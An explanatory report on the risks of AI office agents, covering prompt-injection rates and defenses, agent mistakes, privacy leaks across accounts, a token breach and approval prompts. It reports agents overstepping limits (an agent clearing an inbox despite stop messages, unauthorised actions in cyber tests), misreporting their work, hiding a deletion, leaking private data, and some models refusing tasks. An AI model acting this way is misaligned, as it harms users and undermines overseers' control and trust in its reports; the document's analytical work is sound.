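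The best evidence for this view comes from a test of Claude Cowork in a web browser, with 110 tasks and 10 attempts at each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without the safeguards and never with Auto mode on. Models are also improving quickly. In February, attackers hijacked Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of screen-control tests within 200 attempts. In a similar test in September, they succeeded on only two of 14 tasks with Fable 5.1, even without the probes.

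However, the browser attacks came from a fixed set that Anthropic had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Even with zero successes in 1,100 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.27% (the 95% upper limit, assuming the attempts were independent). At that rate, the 10,000 agents above would face about 27 successful attacks a day. The probes' results in the programming test also show that a persistent attacker can sometimes get past added layers of protection, although that test did not include Auto mode's check on actions.

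Strict filters can also interfere with the user's task. Prompt Guard discards whatever it flags, including information the agent needs. In one test described by Help Net Security, it blocked most attacks on a small model, but the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. A newer method called PIPETTE trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard AgentDojo attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time, and one model finished slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Attackers who rewrote their messages about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the hardest tasks.

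Cherny's view is reasonable for an agent that reads mail and saves drafts, since a rare failure may do little harm. It is much less convincing for an agent that can send a company's files to anyone, because one successful injection could do more harm than all the good the agent has done.

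## Harmful mistakes made without an attacker

Coding agents also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. An agent may lose an instruction during a long task, misread what the user wants, do something the user never asked for, or give a false report of its work. Most of the known cases come from users' posts and interviews, so some are much better documented than others.

### A lost instruction: Summer Yue's inbox

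Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In early 2026 she was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini and testing it on a "toy" inbox of unimportant mail, where it worked well for weeks.

In February, Meta's AI Alignment director gave the agent OpenClaw access to her real inbox. The agent was already archiving old email from some other accounts when she added this one, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She told it to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", and to take no action until she said so.

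The agent started clearing out the inbox anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts with a description of her screenshot, which shows the agent's commands and her replies. One command, labeled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on the agent's keep list. Another note was an instruction to keep looping until everything old was gone. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent three messages telling it to stop, the last in capitals, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes.

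Accounts differ on how much mail the agent deleted. TechBriefly (2026) reported more than 200 emails. The agent later told Yue it had deleted or archived "hundreds". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds were deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the researcher Kate Crawford told a conference in Barcelona the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". That goes further than the agent's commands, which spared recent mail and the messages on its list.

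Yue did not make clear in her posts whether she got the mail back. She probably could have, because the commands in the screenshot were for Gmail and moved messages to the trash, where Gmail keeps them for 30 days. "Deleted" may therefore be too strong a word, although sorting out several hundred misplaced messages is still tedious.

### How well compaction explains the Yue incident

Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces older history with a summary, and that the summary left out her instruction. This is an inference, and confirming it would require seeing the summary.

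The explanation is consistent with the weeks of success on the test inbox. Suppose each email uses 500 tokens and the agent's context window holds 200,000. A test inbox of 100 emails fills a quarter of the window, so the program never needs to compact anything. A real inbox of 10,000 emails would fill the window 25 times. Testing on the small inbox for another month would not have revealed the problem.

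A lost instruction does not fully explain why the agent cleared the inbox. Yue had asked for suggestions, so forgetting to wait for approval would not have given the agent a reason to clear anything. The summary may have merged her request with the archiving job already under way on the other accounts, or an older instruction may have prompted the agent to act. Yue had already deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in its instruction files, but she thought she might have missed one. She had not figured that part out, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

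Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored the stop messages, which were only minutes old. Tom's Hardware noted that commenters told Yue OpenClaw has a built-in command that responds to a plain "stop". Each of her messages contained other words. If the commenters were right, the program may have treated her messages as ordinary chat, which an agent in the middle of a long job might not process until later.

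The agent's reply to Yue seems to contradict her account. When she asked whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had restated the rule, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, so the model could have given that answer without the original instruction in its context. Language models also tend to agree with a user who is upset, so the reply is weak evidence about what was in the context window an hour earlier.

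The agent then saved the rule in a file, MEMORY.md, and promised not to repeat the mistake. Text in that file survives compaction, so a standing rule is safer there than in the chat. The model can still break a rule that is in its context, as later cases show.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said she had grown overconfident. Many users will probably make the same mistake, because people are sensibly advised to test an agent on unimportant data first, and good results are reassuring. Even if the real job is identical to the trial, an agent that completes 20 runs in a row without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 14% (the 95% upper limit, assuming independent runs).

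### Misread requests

People leave a lot out when they ask for something. A user who tells Claude to "cancel Thursday" after Harlow has accepted a call for that day might mean the call or every meeting. A human assistant would guess from experience or ask.

Agents can also miss limits that seem too obvious to mention. A New York venture capitalist had Instinct, a personal agent from a startup, look for tables on the restaurant booking site Resy. The agent checked the site "hundreds of times every hour of the day", and Resy banned him, according to Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*. Checking often is a reasonable way to catch a cancellation, but he lost his account because Resy doesn't allow unapproved bots, a rule the agent either did not find or did not apply.

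Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked a WhatsApp assistant called Faff to book a courier. He ended up with bookings on three platforms and a delayed refund, and the courier begged him to stop the automated calls that came every minute. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* notes that replies from such assistants may come from AI, human staff or both, so it is unclear whether AI or staff made the extra bookings. A similar mistake in an office would be sending three meeting invitations to the same client.

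Some failures that look like misreadings are probably ordinary software bugs. James Frakes, who sells vacant land in California, had Meta's Muse answer questions from buyers on Facebook Marketplace. He allowed it to follow up with buyers who had stopped replying, but told it to flag any offers or negotiations to him. After a couple of good days, he woke up to find that it had sent the message "$1" to a dozen buyers of properties that typically cost $20,000 to $100,000.

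When asked about this, a Meta spokeswoman pointed to a similar case, which she called a "display error" that put the wrong characters in outgoing messages. Meta had fixed that error, according to *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, a Wall Street Journal column in Hindustan Times. A display error is plausible here too, since programmers often use "$1" as a placeholder for text that software should fill in. If that is what happened, Muse may have understood Frakes correctly, and testing the model alone would not have caught the error.

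### Actions beyond the request

An agent may understand a request and then go further than the user wanted. The AI Incident Database describes a case in which Instinct sent an email from the founder of Moxxie Ventures, an investment firm, without asking first. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission in tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic has also described test agents that took unauthorized actions on government websites.

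Users sometimes welcome an agent's initiative. Saumya Saxena, who works for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told Mint that Instinct found a tax notice in his email, saw that he had not dealt with it, asked for his login details and then resolved the matter. He was delighted, and said he would otherwise have paid an accountant. Nobody had asked Instinct to look for tax notices, but it could not go ahead until Saxena gave it the login. With the email from Moxxie's founder, the agent already had all the access it needed, so it did not have to stop and ask.

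This makes unrequested actions hard to remove through training. A model that never does anything extra would be safer but less useful, and users give an agent more access when its extra actions help them. Whether an extra step is welcome also depends on facts the agent may not have. Most users would be pleased if the agent reminded Harlow about an unpaid invoice, but not if their boss had agreed by phone that morning to give Harlow another month.

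The most serious overreach on record occurred during a hacking challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute gave to agents as a security test. Some agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet, including creating fake identities and targeting real software developers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026). The institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) and found no real-world harm. Scientific American reported that most came from an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a couple from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

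An agent told to break into something is already working close to the limits of what is allowed, so 8% is a poor guide to how an agent handles email. But these agents went wrong by pursuing their assigned goal through means nobody had approved, which could also happen in office work. For example, an office agent that cannot open a file might look for another account that can.

### False reports of what the agent did

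Business Insider reported in September 2026 that an Instinct agent had taken a login code from a user's Gmail and then incorrectly described how it had logged in. Attackers can use emailed codes in the same way to take over accounts, but here the agent acted on its own. From the email alone, the user could tell that someone had tried to log in, but not who had read the code or why.

Instinct's design makes such a report hard to check because its agent uses a private browser that the user can neither watch live nor take over. The Wall Street Journal columnist found this when she tested several agents. Users could watch the others.

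Agents have given users false reports before. According to Windows Central, a coding agent from the company Replit made a destructive deletion during a 12-day programming experiment in 2025 and then tried to hide it. Whether the agent lied or simply produced a plausible account without checking the record, the user is left with a confident but false description of what happened.

Agents also fail to report problems, which is less dramatic but probably more common. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two of its tests, its new GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The company added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

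Suppose the agent is listing Harlow's unpaid invoices and cannot open one of the seven PDFs. If it reports the problem, the user can deal with it in a minute. Otherwise, the user gets a tidy spreadsheet with six invoices and a total that is too low, and may not find out until Harlow complains. The agent has not exceeded its permissions or changed anything in the account. A log of tool calls would show the failed attempt to open the file, but office workers seldom read logs.

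### A study designed to provoke failures

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these failures in more detail. The team gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, file storage and lasting memory. The agents could run commands on their computers and chat with people and each other on Discord, a messaging service. For two weeks, about 20 AI researchers tried to make them fail. Some posed as attackers, while others made requests an ordinary colleague might make.

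The paper describes 11 cases. Agents followed orders from people who were not their owners and disclosed private information. Some got stuck in loops that used up computing resources. One agent refused a researcher's direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's email, but forwarded the whole message unredacted when the researcher asked for that instead. The agent apparently recognized the number as sensitive only when someone asked for it specifically.

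In another case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it tried to keep the password private by resetting its whole local mail setup. It then falsely reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the mail provider's server, and the owner had lost a working mail connection.

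The study shows that these failures can happen with ordinary tools, but it cannot show how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, could keep trying until something failed, and then chose representative cases to write up. Calculating a rate for ordinary use would require a count of ordinary tasks, including those that went well. The agents also ran on models from early 2026, in a setup with fewer restrictions than most commercial products have.

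Press stories have a similar limitation because, as with prompt injection, many failures may go unnoticed. The public knows of only a handful of embarrassing incidents involving Muse, which has more than five million downloads.

### Measured rates of unrequested actions

AI companies can calculate rates from their own tests because they know the number of tasks. For the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI built a test based on a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

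The 48% rate applies only to tasks chosen to provoke overstepping. If one office task in 50 involved that kind of obstacle, and the model behaved as it did in the test, it would overstep in about 1% of all tasks. The result of zero does not rule out rare failures, but the drop from 48% is far too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size.

In OpenAI's tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, which OpenAI says include unauthorized transactions, data loss and excessive access. The GPT-6.2 models, released in November, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. The trend over 2026 is therefore toward fewer unrequested actions, at least in OpenAI's own tests.

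The rise in omitted obstacles complicates this. A model that stays within its limits will more often have to hand back unfinished work, and the user needs to know it is unfinished. If training discourages overreach more effectively than it encourages models to admit they got stuck, some failures that leave traces in the mailbox may be replaced by omissions from the model's report, which are harder to notice because they leave no trace. OpenAI's results are too limited to show that this is happening, since the omissions appeared in only two tests and the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's other alignment tests.

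These tests also leave out some of the causes described above. A model with a perfect score could still lose an instruction because the program around it wrote a bad summary, or send "$1" to a buyer because of a faulty template. An office worker needs to know how often the whole product makes harmful mistakes in a real mailbox, and the companies' tests of simulated work only approximate that.

### Which actions the user can undo

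How much a mistake costs depends heavily on whether the user can reverse it. The table covers common office actions.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | Yes, by deleting it | Nothing |
| Archive or label mail | Yes | Messages the user missed in the meantime |
| Move mail to the trash | Yes, for 30 days in Gmail | Messages the user missed in the meantime |
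| Delete mail permanently | Usually not | Copies that other people hold |
| Create a mail filter | Yes, once the user notices it | Mail that the filter has already moved |
| Change a meeting | Yes | Notices that attendees have already received |
| Share a document | Partly, by withdrawing access | Anything people have read or copied |
| Make a booking or payment | Depends on the seller | Fees and delayed refunds |
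| Send, reply to or forward an email | No | The recipient's copy |
| Enter private data on an outside website | No | Whatever the site has stored |

Even reversible actions are harder to undo in bulk. Archiving a message in Gmail only removes it from the inbox view, but if an agent archives 300 messages by mistake, they get mixed in with thousands that the user archived on purpose. Restoring them is very tedious unless there is a list of the messages the agent archived.

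How soon the user notices a mistake also matters, because Gmail permanently erases trashed mail after about a month. If a weekly scheduled task trashes the wrong newsletters, the user can restore them within that time, but if it has been trashing a supplier's statements for several months, the older ones are already gone.

Sent mail is hard to undo because the recipient has a copy that the user does not control. Gmail's "Undo send" only holds a message back for up to 30 seconds, which doesn't help if the user isn't watching when the agent sends it. Outlook can sometimes recall a message, but only within the same organization. An apology or a correction may limit the damage from a wrong price, but not from a salary list sent to the whole department.

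Users also cannot fully take back information they have shared with the agent. In August 2026, an Instinct user who had disconnected Google found that the agent could still summarize emails it had retained, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The Wall Street Journal's columnist advises people who stop using an agent to wipe its memory as well as disconnect their accounts.

Suppose the daily brief handles 40 emails each working day, or 10,400 a year, and the agent makes a serious mistake in one reply out of 1,000. That is about ten bad replies a year. The user can catch and delete them if the agent only saves drafts, but if it sends the replies itself, they go straight to the recipients.

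## Agents that reach both personal and work accounts

Someone who uses one agent for everything will usually connect it to both work and personal accounts. The agent can then put a personal fact in a work message, or the reverse, even if nobody attacks it and all its permissions are set correctly. Connecting both kinds of account also means that a breach of a consumer product can spread to the user's employer.

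### How accounts get mixed

People often have good reasons to mix accounts. A user who wants an agent to schedule client calls around the school run has to let it see a private calendar. Another may already pay for a personal agent and connect their work mailbox to it because their company hasn't provided an agent. These connections usually belong to the user's account with the agent rather than to a single task. For example, OpenAI says that a user who links ChatGPT to Slack can search their Slack messages from within ChatGPT as well as chat with it in Slack.

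An agent can also reach both personal and work accounts without a connector. Many people stay signed in to a personal and a work Google account in the same browser. An agent that controls the browser can switch between them or send a message from the wrong one. On a home laptop, an agent with access to files may find the family's tax returns next to a folder that syncs with the office.

An agent's memory can mix personal and work information even if the user never connects both kinds of account. If someone asks an agent on Sunday for advice about a divorce and the agent saves a note, that note may still be there on Monday when the agent drafts an email to their manager. Deleting the note may not remove the information, because agents also turn what they learn into preferences and skills. The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) examines what happens when the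 same private fact reaches several of these stores.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, found a similar problem with shared accounts, which could expose one person's prompts and the assistant's answers to the other users.

### The declined meeting

Dana invites the user to a call about Harlow on Thursday at three. The user declines, and Dana asks why on Slack. Between meetings, the user tells Claude to "let Dana know why I can't make Thursday".

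Claude finds nothing at that time in the work calendar. It then checks the private calendar, which the user connected in the spring to avoid double bookings, and finds a cardiology appointment. It writes to Dana that the user is seeing a cardiologist at three and suggests Friday instead.

The user had given Claude permission to read the calendar and post in Slack, and had asked it to give a reason, so security software that looks for intruders would have found nothing unusual.

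The disclosure was still wrong, because the user had connected the calendar to protect their time, not to tell colleagues about their health. Contextual integrity is the theory that information should follow the norms of its setting. Under this theory, Claude could mention the appointment to the user's spouse but not to Dana. "I have another appointment then" would have answered the question. If Claude was unsure how much to tell Dana, it could have asked the user.

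A rule against mentioning medical appointments would go too far, because the user might want HR to know about this one to arrange sick leave, or Dana might be the friend who is driving them there. A narrower permission, such as Google's free/busy scope, would have worked better because Claude could have avoided double bookings without seeing what the appointment was for.

### How often agents disclose too much

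Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 models on 117 scenarios much like this one. In each scenario, simulated apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list, contained some facts the agent had to pass on and others it had to keep private. Although nobody attacked the agent, the models leaked private information in 67.9% of scenarios on average. The rate varied widely between models.

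| Model | Passed on everything required | Leaked something private | Declined or avoided the task | Leaked when it attempted the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.1% | 82.9% | 2.6% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

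GPT-5.4 leaked almost as rarely as Opus 4.7, but largely because it avoided so many tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at passing on the required facts, but it leaked in all but two scenarios. A user who chose a model for how well it completes tasks could therefore end up with the one that leaks most often.

The rates are too high to apply to everyday use, because the researchers had software search for scenarios that made other models leak, but they are useful for comparing models. In a smaller trial, Opus 4.7 operated the apps itself and leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message. In one run, the user asked it to send Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. All 12 items were unfinished. Opus 4.7 took the request too literally, as Claude did with the declined meeting, and sent the whole list, including errands involving the vet, the plumber and the dry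 cleaner.

When the researchers told three of the models to name the recipient and consider what that person should know before writing, leaks in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% on average. The share of scenarios in which the models passed on the required facts rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate filter that removed private-looking text from finished messages also reduced leaks, but it deleted so much useful information that the success rate dropped to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it could not separate the details the recipient needed from the rest.

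Newer models still make such mistakes. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 110 ordinary requests in nine simulated workplaces. In one request, a manager asks for a meeting with an employee named Quinn to put her on a formal improvement plan. The agent should book the meeting, but the whole company can see the calendar, so a descriptive title would reveal information about Quinn's performance. Other tasks involve different risks, such as deleting files that somebody still needs.

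Each model tried every task five times. GPT-6 Astra avoided harm in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 managed this on 37.3% of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on only 9.1%. One unsafe attempt was enough to fail a task, so these figures give only a range for the chance of harm in a single attempt. That range was 5.5% to 27.3% for Astra and 12.5% to 62.7% for Fable 5.1.

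The tasks were also chosen to be hard enough that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed them about two times in three. The same model judged the results and agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90% of the time. With five attempts per task, even occasional false alarms by the judge could noticeably lower a model's score.

In half of the tasks that Astra failed, it had found the relevant restriction and broken it anyway, so giving it more background would not have prevented those failures. When the request itself broke no rule, all four models were more reliable with files than with messages. Astra was consistently safe on 96.4% of such file tasks but only 65.6% of the communication tasks.

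### Who receives the information

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Microsoft, tested nine older models on 125 office tasks. In each task, the agent's searches returned four facts the recipient needed and four they should not see. Depending on the model, the agent leaked at least one private fact in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. The models leaked significantly more to superiors than to staff, and generally less to people outside the company than to those inside.

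The models seem to treat outsiders as the main danger, which makes sense for trade secrets but less so for a user's private life. Someone with a heart condition may worry more about their manager finding out than about an outsider like Harlow finding out. DeepSeek-R1, the most discreet model, passed on only about half of the facts the recipients needed.

The risk of leaks grows when agents combine information from different parts of one person's life. In *AgentSocialBench* (2026), agents without privacy instructions that coordinated across such areas leaked private information at roughly two to three times the rate of those that carried messages between people. Leaks were most common when the private fact was closely tied to the task, as in the declined meeting, where the appointment is both the private fact and the reason for the scheduling conflict.

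The recipient may also be another company's agent trying to get private data. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tests this with a user's assistant that arranges a trip, a home purchase or insurance with an outside agent, which asks for personal details and gives plausible reasons. The benchmark includes 611 such requests, aimed at 12 invented users with emails, calendars, and medical and financial records.

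In one example, a home buyer's email says that the couple needs two or three bedrooms, hopes to have children and has booked a fertility consultation. An estate agent needs to know the number of bedrooms, but not about the consultation. The assistant has to share only the useful part of the email, which is harder than deciding whether to share all of it.

In the best-known result, GPT-5 violated privacy in up to 88% of cases when planning trips. Its rate across all three kinds of task was 84.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate for trip planning, at 27.6%. When information was relevant to buying a home or insurance, Claude Sonnet 4 gave away too much detail in more than 90% of attempts. It disclosed irrelevant information in 58% to 72% of attempts.

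These figures come from testing 2025 models with requests designed to extract a secret, so they are weak evidence of how often a current agent would leak to an honest hotel. But the tradeoff between protecting secrets and completing tasks was already clear. Claude Haiku 3.5 leaked in only about a third of the travel attempts but completed just 65% of the plan, compared with 97% for GPT-5.

### Secrets that memory puts together

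An agent that remembers earlier sessions can work out a secret the user never told it. Suppose a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and the booking code in another. A third session includes a public directory that lists the code under a counseling program. Each record is harmless on its own, but together they show that the user is going to counseling on that date. When the user later asks for a packing list, the agent might mention the counseling.

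Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built 288 cases like this and tested them with six memory systems. None of the tasks required the secret, and the model was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. They counted a disclosure when at least two of three answers stated the complete secret. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model received the full history instead.

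All these figures come from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. A stronger model might reveal less, but it would also be better at connecting the facts. Checking each note for sensitive content before saving it would not solve the problem, because no single note is sensitive. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that many standard tests clear the agent's memory between tasks, so they would miss the problem too.

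Users cannot rely on the agent to tell them about a leak. *AgentTell* (2026) studied what browser agents reveal through the pages they open. In one test, Claude opened a guide for Premium customers, which revealed the user's plan in the site's log. It then assured the user that it had not shared their plan with the website. In 34.5% of 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account details. An agent could reveal a user's religion in the same way by opening a congregation's registration page.

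### Shared agents at work

When colleagues share an agent, it can mix their access as well as one person's personal and work accounts. It may use one colleague's account to answer another's question. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own access for someone who doesn't have that access.

The builder of an OpenAI workspace agent chooses between two settings for each connected app, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. With an end-user account, everyone who runs the agent signs in with their own account. With an agent-owned account, everyone uses the same connection, which can be the builder's personal account.

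In Slack, builders have to use shared connections for all of an agent's apps. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack cannot pause a run for each person to sign in. An agent that was limited to each colleague's own access in ChatGPT may therefore lose that limit when its builder adds it to a Slack channel.

Suppose the user builds an agent to answer questions about Harlow, connects their own Gmail to it and adds it to the project's Slack channel. A contractor in the channel asks what discount Harlow got last year. The contractor can't open the user's mailbox, but the agent can, and it posts the answer for everyone in the channel to read. Gmail can't identify who asked, because the request comes through the user's connection.

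OpenAI warns builders that colleagues may get data or act through the builder's account. It recommends using a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, and giving it only the access the agent needs. By default, the agent asks for approval before it changes or sends anything, but builders can turn this off for some apps. Reading email doesn't require approval, so this default would not protect the Harlow discount.

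Builders can also restrict what an agent asks an app to do, for example by allowing email only to addresses at one company. These restrictions don't filter what the app sends back. If a builder blocks searches for the word "confidential", the agent may still receive a confidential email when it searches for another term, such as "Harlow".

Other products handle this differently:

| Where someone asks | Whose account the agent uses | What they can get |
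|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT workspace agent, end-user setting | Their own | What they could already open |
| ChatGPT workspace agent, agent-owned setting | A service account or the builder's | Whatever that account can open |
| ChatGPT workspace agent in Slack | A service account or the builder's | Whatever that account can open |
| Claude in a Slack channel | Service accounts that an administrator sets up | Whatever those accounts can open in that channel |
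| Claude in a Slack direct message | Their own, with their personal connectors | What they could already open |
| Their copy of a colleague's scheduled ChatGPT task that uses Slack | Their own | What they could already open |

Anthropic lets anyone in a connected Slack workspace use Claude in channels by default, even without a Claude account, though a company can limit this to its members. The last row is based on OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT*, which explains that sharing a task does not transfer the owner's connection or message history.

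The agent's memory can be shared too. OpenAI keeps a workspace agent's memory separate for each user in ChatGPT, but in Slack everyone in a channel shares it. Something a manager tells the agent there in January could affect its answer to a new member of the channel in June.

A company that relies on the model itself to refuse improper requests may get very different results depending on the model. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models as gatekeepers for information that only some users were allowed to see. Other users also asked for it, sometimes falsely claiming permission. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping users who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.1 for helpfulness, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GLM-5.3 did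 well on both, scoring 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helpfulness.

Restricting access to information can be harder when a second agent can request it for a user. In *GreyZone* (2026), an ordinary employee wanted details from a merger memo meant for management. The employee could not contact the private agent that held the memo, but the team's shared agent could. After the employee falsely claimed to have approval, the shared agent fetched the details and posted them to the group.

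Ordinary software can look up whether someone may see a file, so the model does not have to judge this from the conversation. *Harness-MU* (2026) moved this check outside the model and reported that doing so protected private data in every access-control attack it tested, with four different models.

### The Context.ai and Vercel breach

In April 2026, an employee's use of a consumer office agent led to a break-in at Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other companies. The agent came from Context.ai, which had released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in other apps the user connected.

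Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work Google account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's Google settings appear to have let the employee approve this access, according to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026).

The break-in began at Context.ai around February. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces it to an employee there whose computer was infected with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and login tokens. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. In March, the attacker used the stolen credentials to enter Context.ai's systems on Amazon's cloud and copied access tokens belonging to users of the office product.

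Context.ai noticed the intruder that month. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut the product down. But it realized only in April, after Vercel provided information, that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens.

One token apparently gave the attacker access to the Vercel employee's Google account. The attacker then got into the employee's Vercel account and then some of the company's internal systems, according to Vercel (2026). Neither company has explained exactly how the attacker moved from the Google account to the internal systems. There is no public evidence that the attacker used the employee's mailbox to reset other passwords, though access to a mailbox can be enough to do that.

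Inside Vercel, the attacker read customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program needs to run, and they often include database passwords or payment service keys. Developers could mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody could read it back later, but they had to do this for each one.

| Data or system | Was it exposed? |
|---|---|
| The employee's Google and Vercel accounts | Yes |
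| Customers' variables not marked sensitive | Yes, for a limited number of customers |
| Customers' variables marked sensitive | Apparently not |
| Software packages that Vercel publishes for other developers | No sign of tampering, after checks with GitHub, Microsoft and others |
| Context.ai's separate product for companies | No, according to Context.ai |
| Vercel's source code and about 580 employee records | Unverified; someone on a criminal forum claimed to have them |

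Vercel announced the breach on April 19 and told the affected customers to replace their passwords and keys. It later found a few more accounts that the attacker had compromised, and closed the incident on October 16. One customer said that OpenAI had warned him on April 10 about a leaked key that he kept only in Vercel. If he is right, a key had leaked at least nine days before the announcement, though this does not show that Vercel knew.

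The attacker used the token without going through Context.ai's agent, and there is no sign that the agent did anything wrong. The attack did not need prompt injection, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would not have helped, and neither would an approval prompt. A narrower grant would have helped, because if the employee had allowed access to only a few presentations, the attacker could have used the token to open only those.

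The user also had no control over how well Context.ai protected the token. A company that stores tokens for many people is an attractive target, because one theft can give an attacker access to all their accounts. Vercel warned that this theft could affect hundreds of Context.ai's users across many organizations.

In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, to copy customer records from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts and read email in a few Google accounts. Many of those companies had connected Drift on purpose, so a ban on unapproved tools would not have protected them.

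## Approval prompts and automated review of actions

An agent with permission to send email may still need a person or a second model to approve each message. This check helps only if the reviewer can tell a bad action from a good one. In Anthropic's largest test, people missed most of the dangerous commands they saw, while an automated reviewer blocked most of them.

### The choices and the defaults

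A user can approve each action, approve a type of action permanently, or let a second model decide. Claude has Manual and Auto modes, and a third mode, Skip, in which neither the user nor an automated check reviews actions.

Each connector tool also has its own setting, which can be misleading. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explains that Gmail tools that write or delete are set to "Needs approval" by default. But in Auto mode, according to Anthropic, a tool with that label runs without asking unless the check flags the action, so someone who sees "Needs approval" next to the send tool could reasonably expect a prompt and not get one. A tool set to "Always allow" usually skips the check too.

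ChatGPT has four app permission levels, from asking before it reads anything to allowing every action. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, "Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another setting overrides it. OpenAI's examples of riskier actions include sending messages or invitations and editing or deleting records. Mistral's office agent, Work, normally asks before it sends or changes anything, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*.

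| Product and default | Send an email | Change a calendar event | Delete a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Pro, Max and Ultra plans (Auto) | Sends it unless the check flags it | Changes it unless the check flags it | Asks before permanent deletion, but may move a Google Drive file to the trash without asking |
| Claude on Enterprise plans (Manual) | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| ChatGPT ("Allow low-risk actions") | May ask or refuse | May ask or refuse | May ask or refuse |
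| Mistral Work | Asks | Asks | Asks |

Anthropic says that, by default, members of Team and Enterprise organizations must approve once per task the use of tools that change things, so a Team member in Auto mode may still see a prompt. Auto is the default in the Chrome side panel, even for Enterprise users, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that in any mode, Claude needs explicit permission to permanently delete emails or files. That requirement does not apply when Claude controls the user's screen.

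Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises switching to Manual when a mistake would be hard to undo, such as when sending messages. Manual is not the default for most individual subscribers, even for these actions.

### What approval rates can show

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and a newer figure is 97%. The company attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

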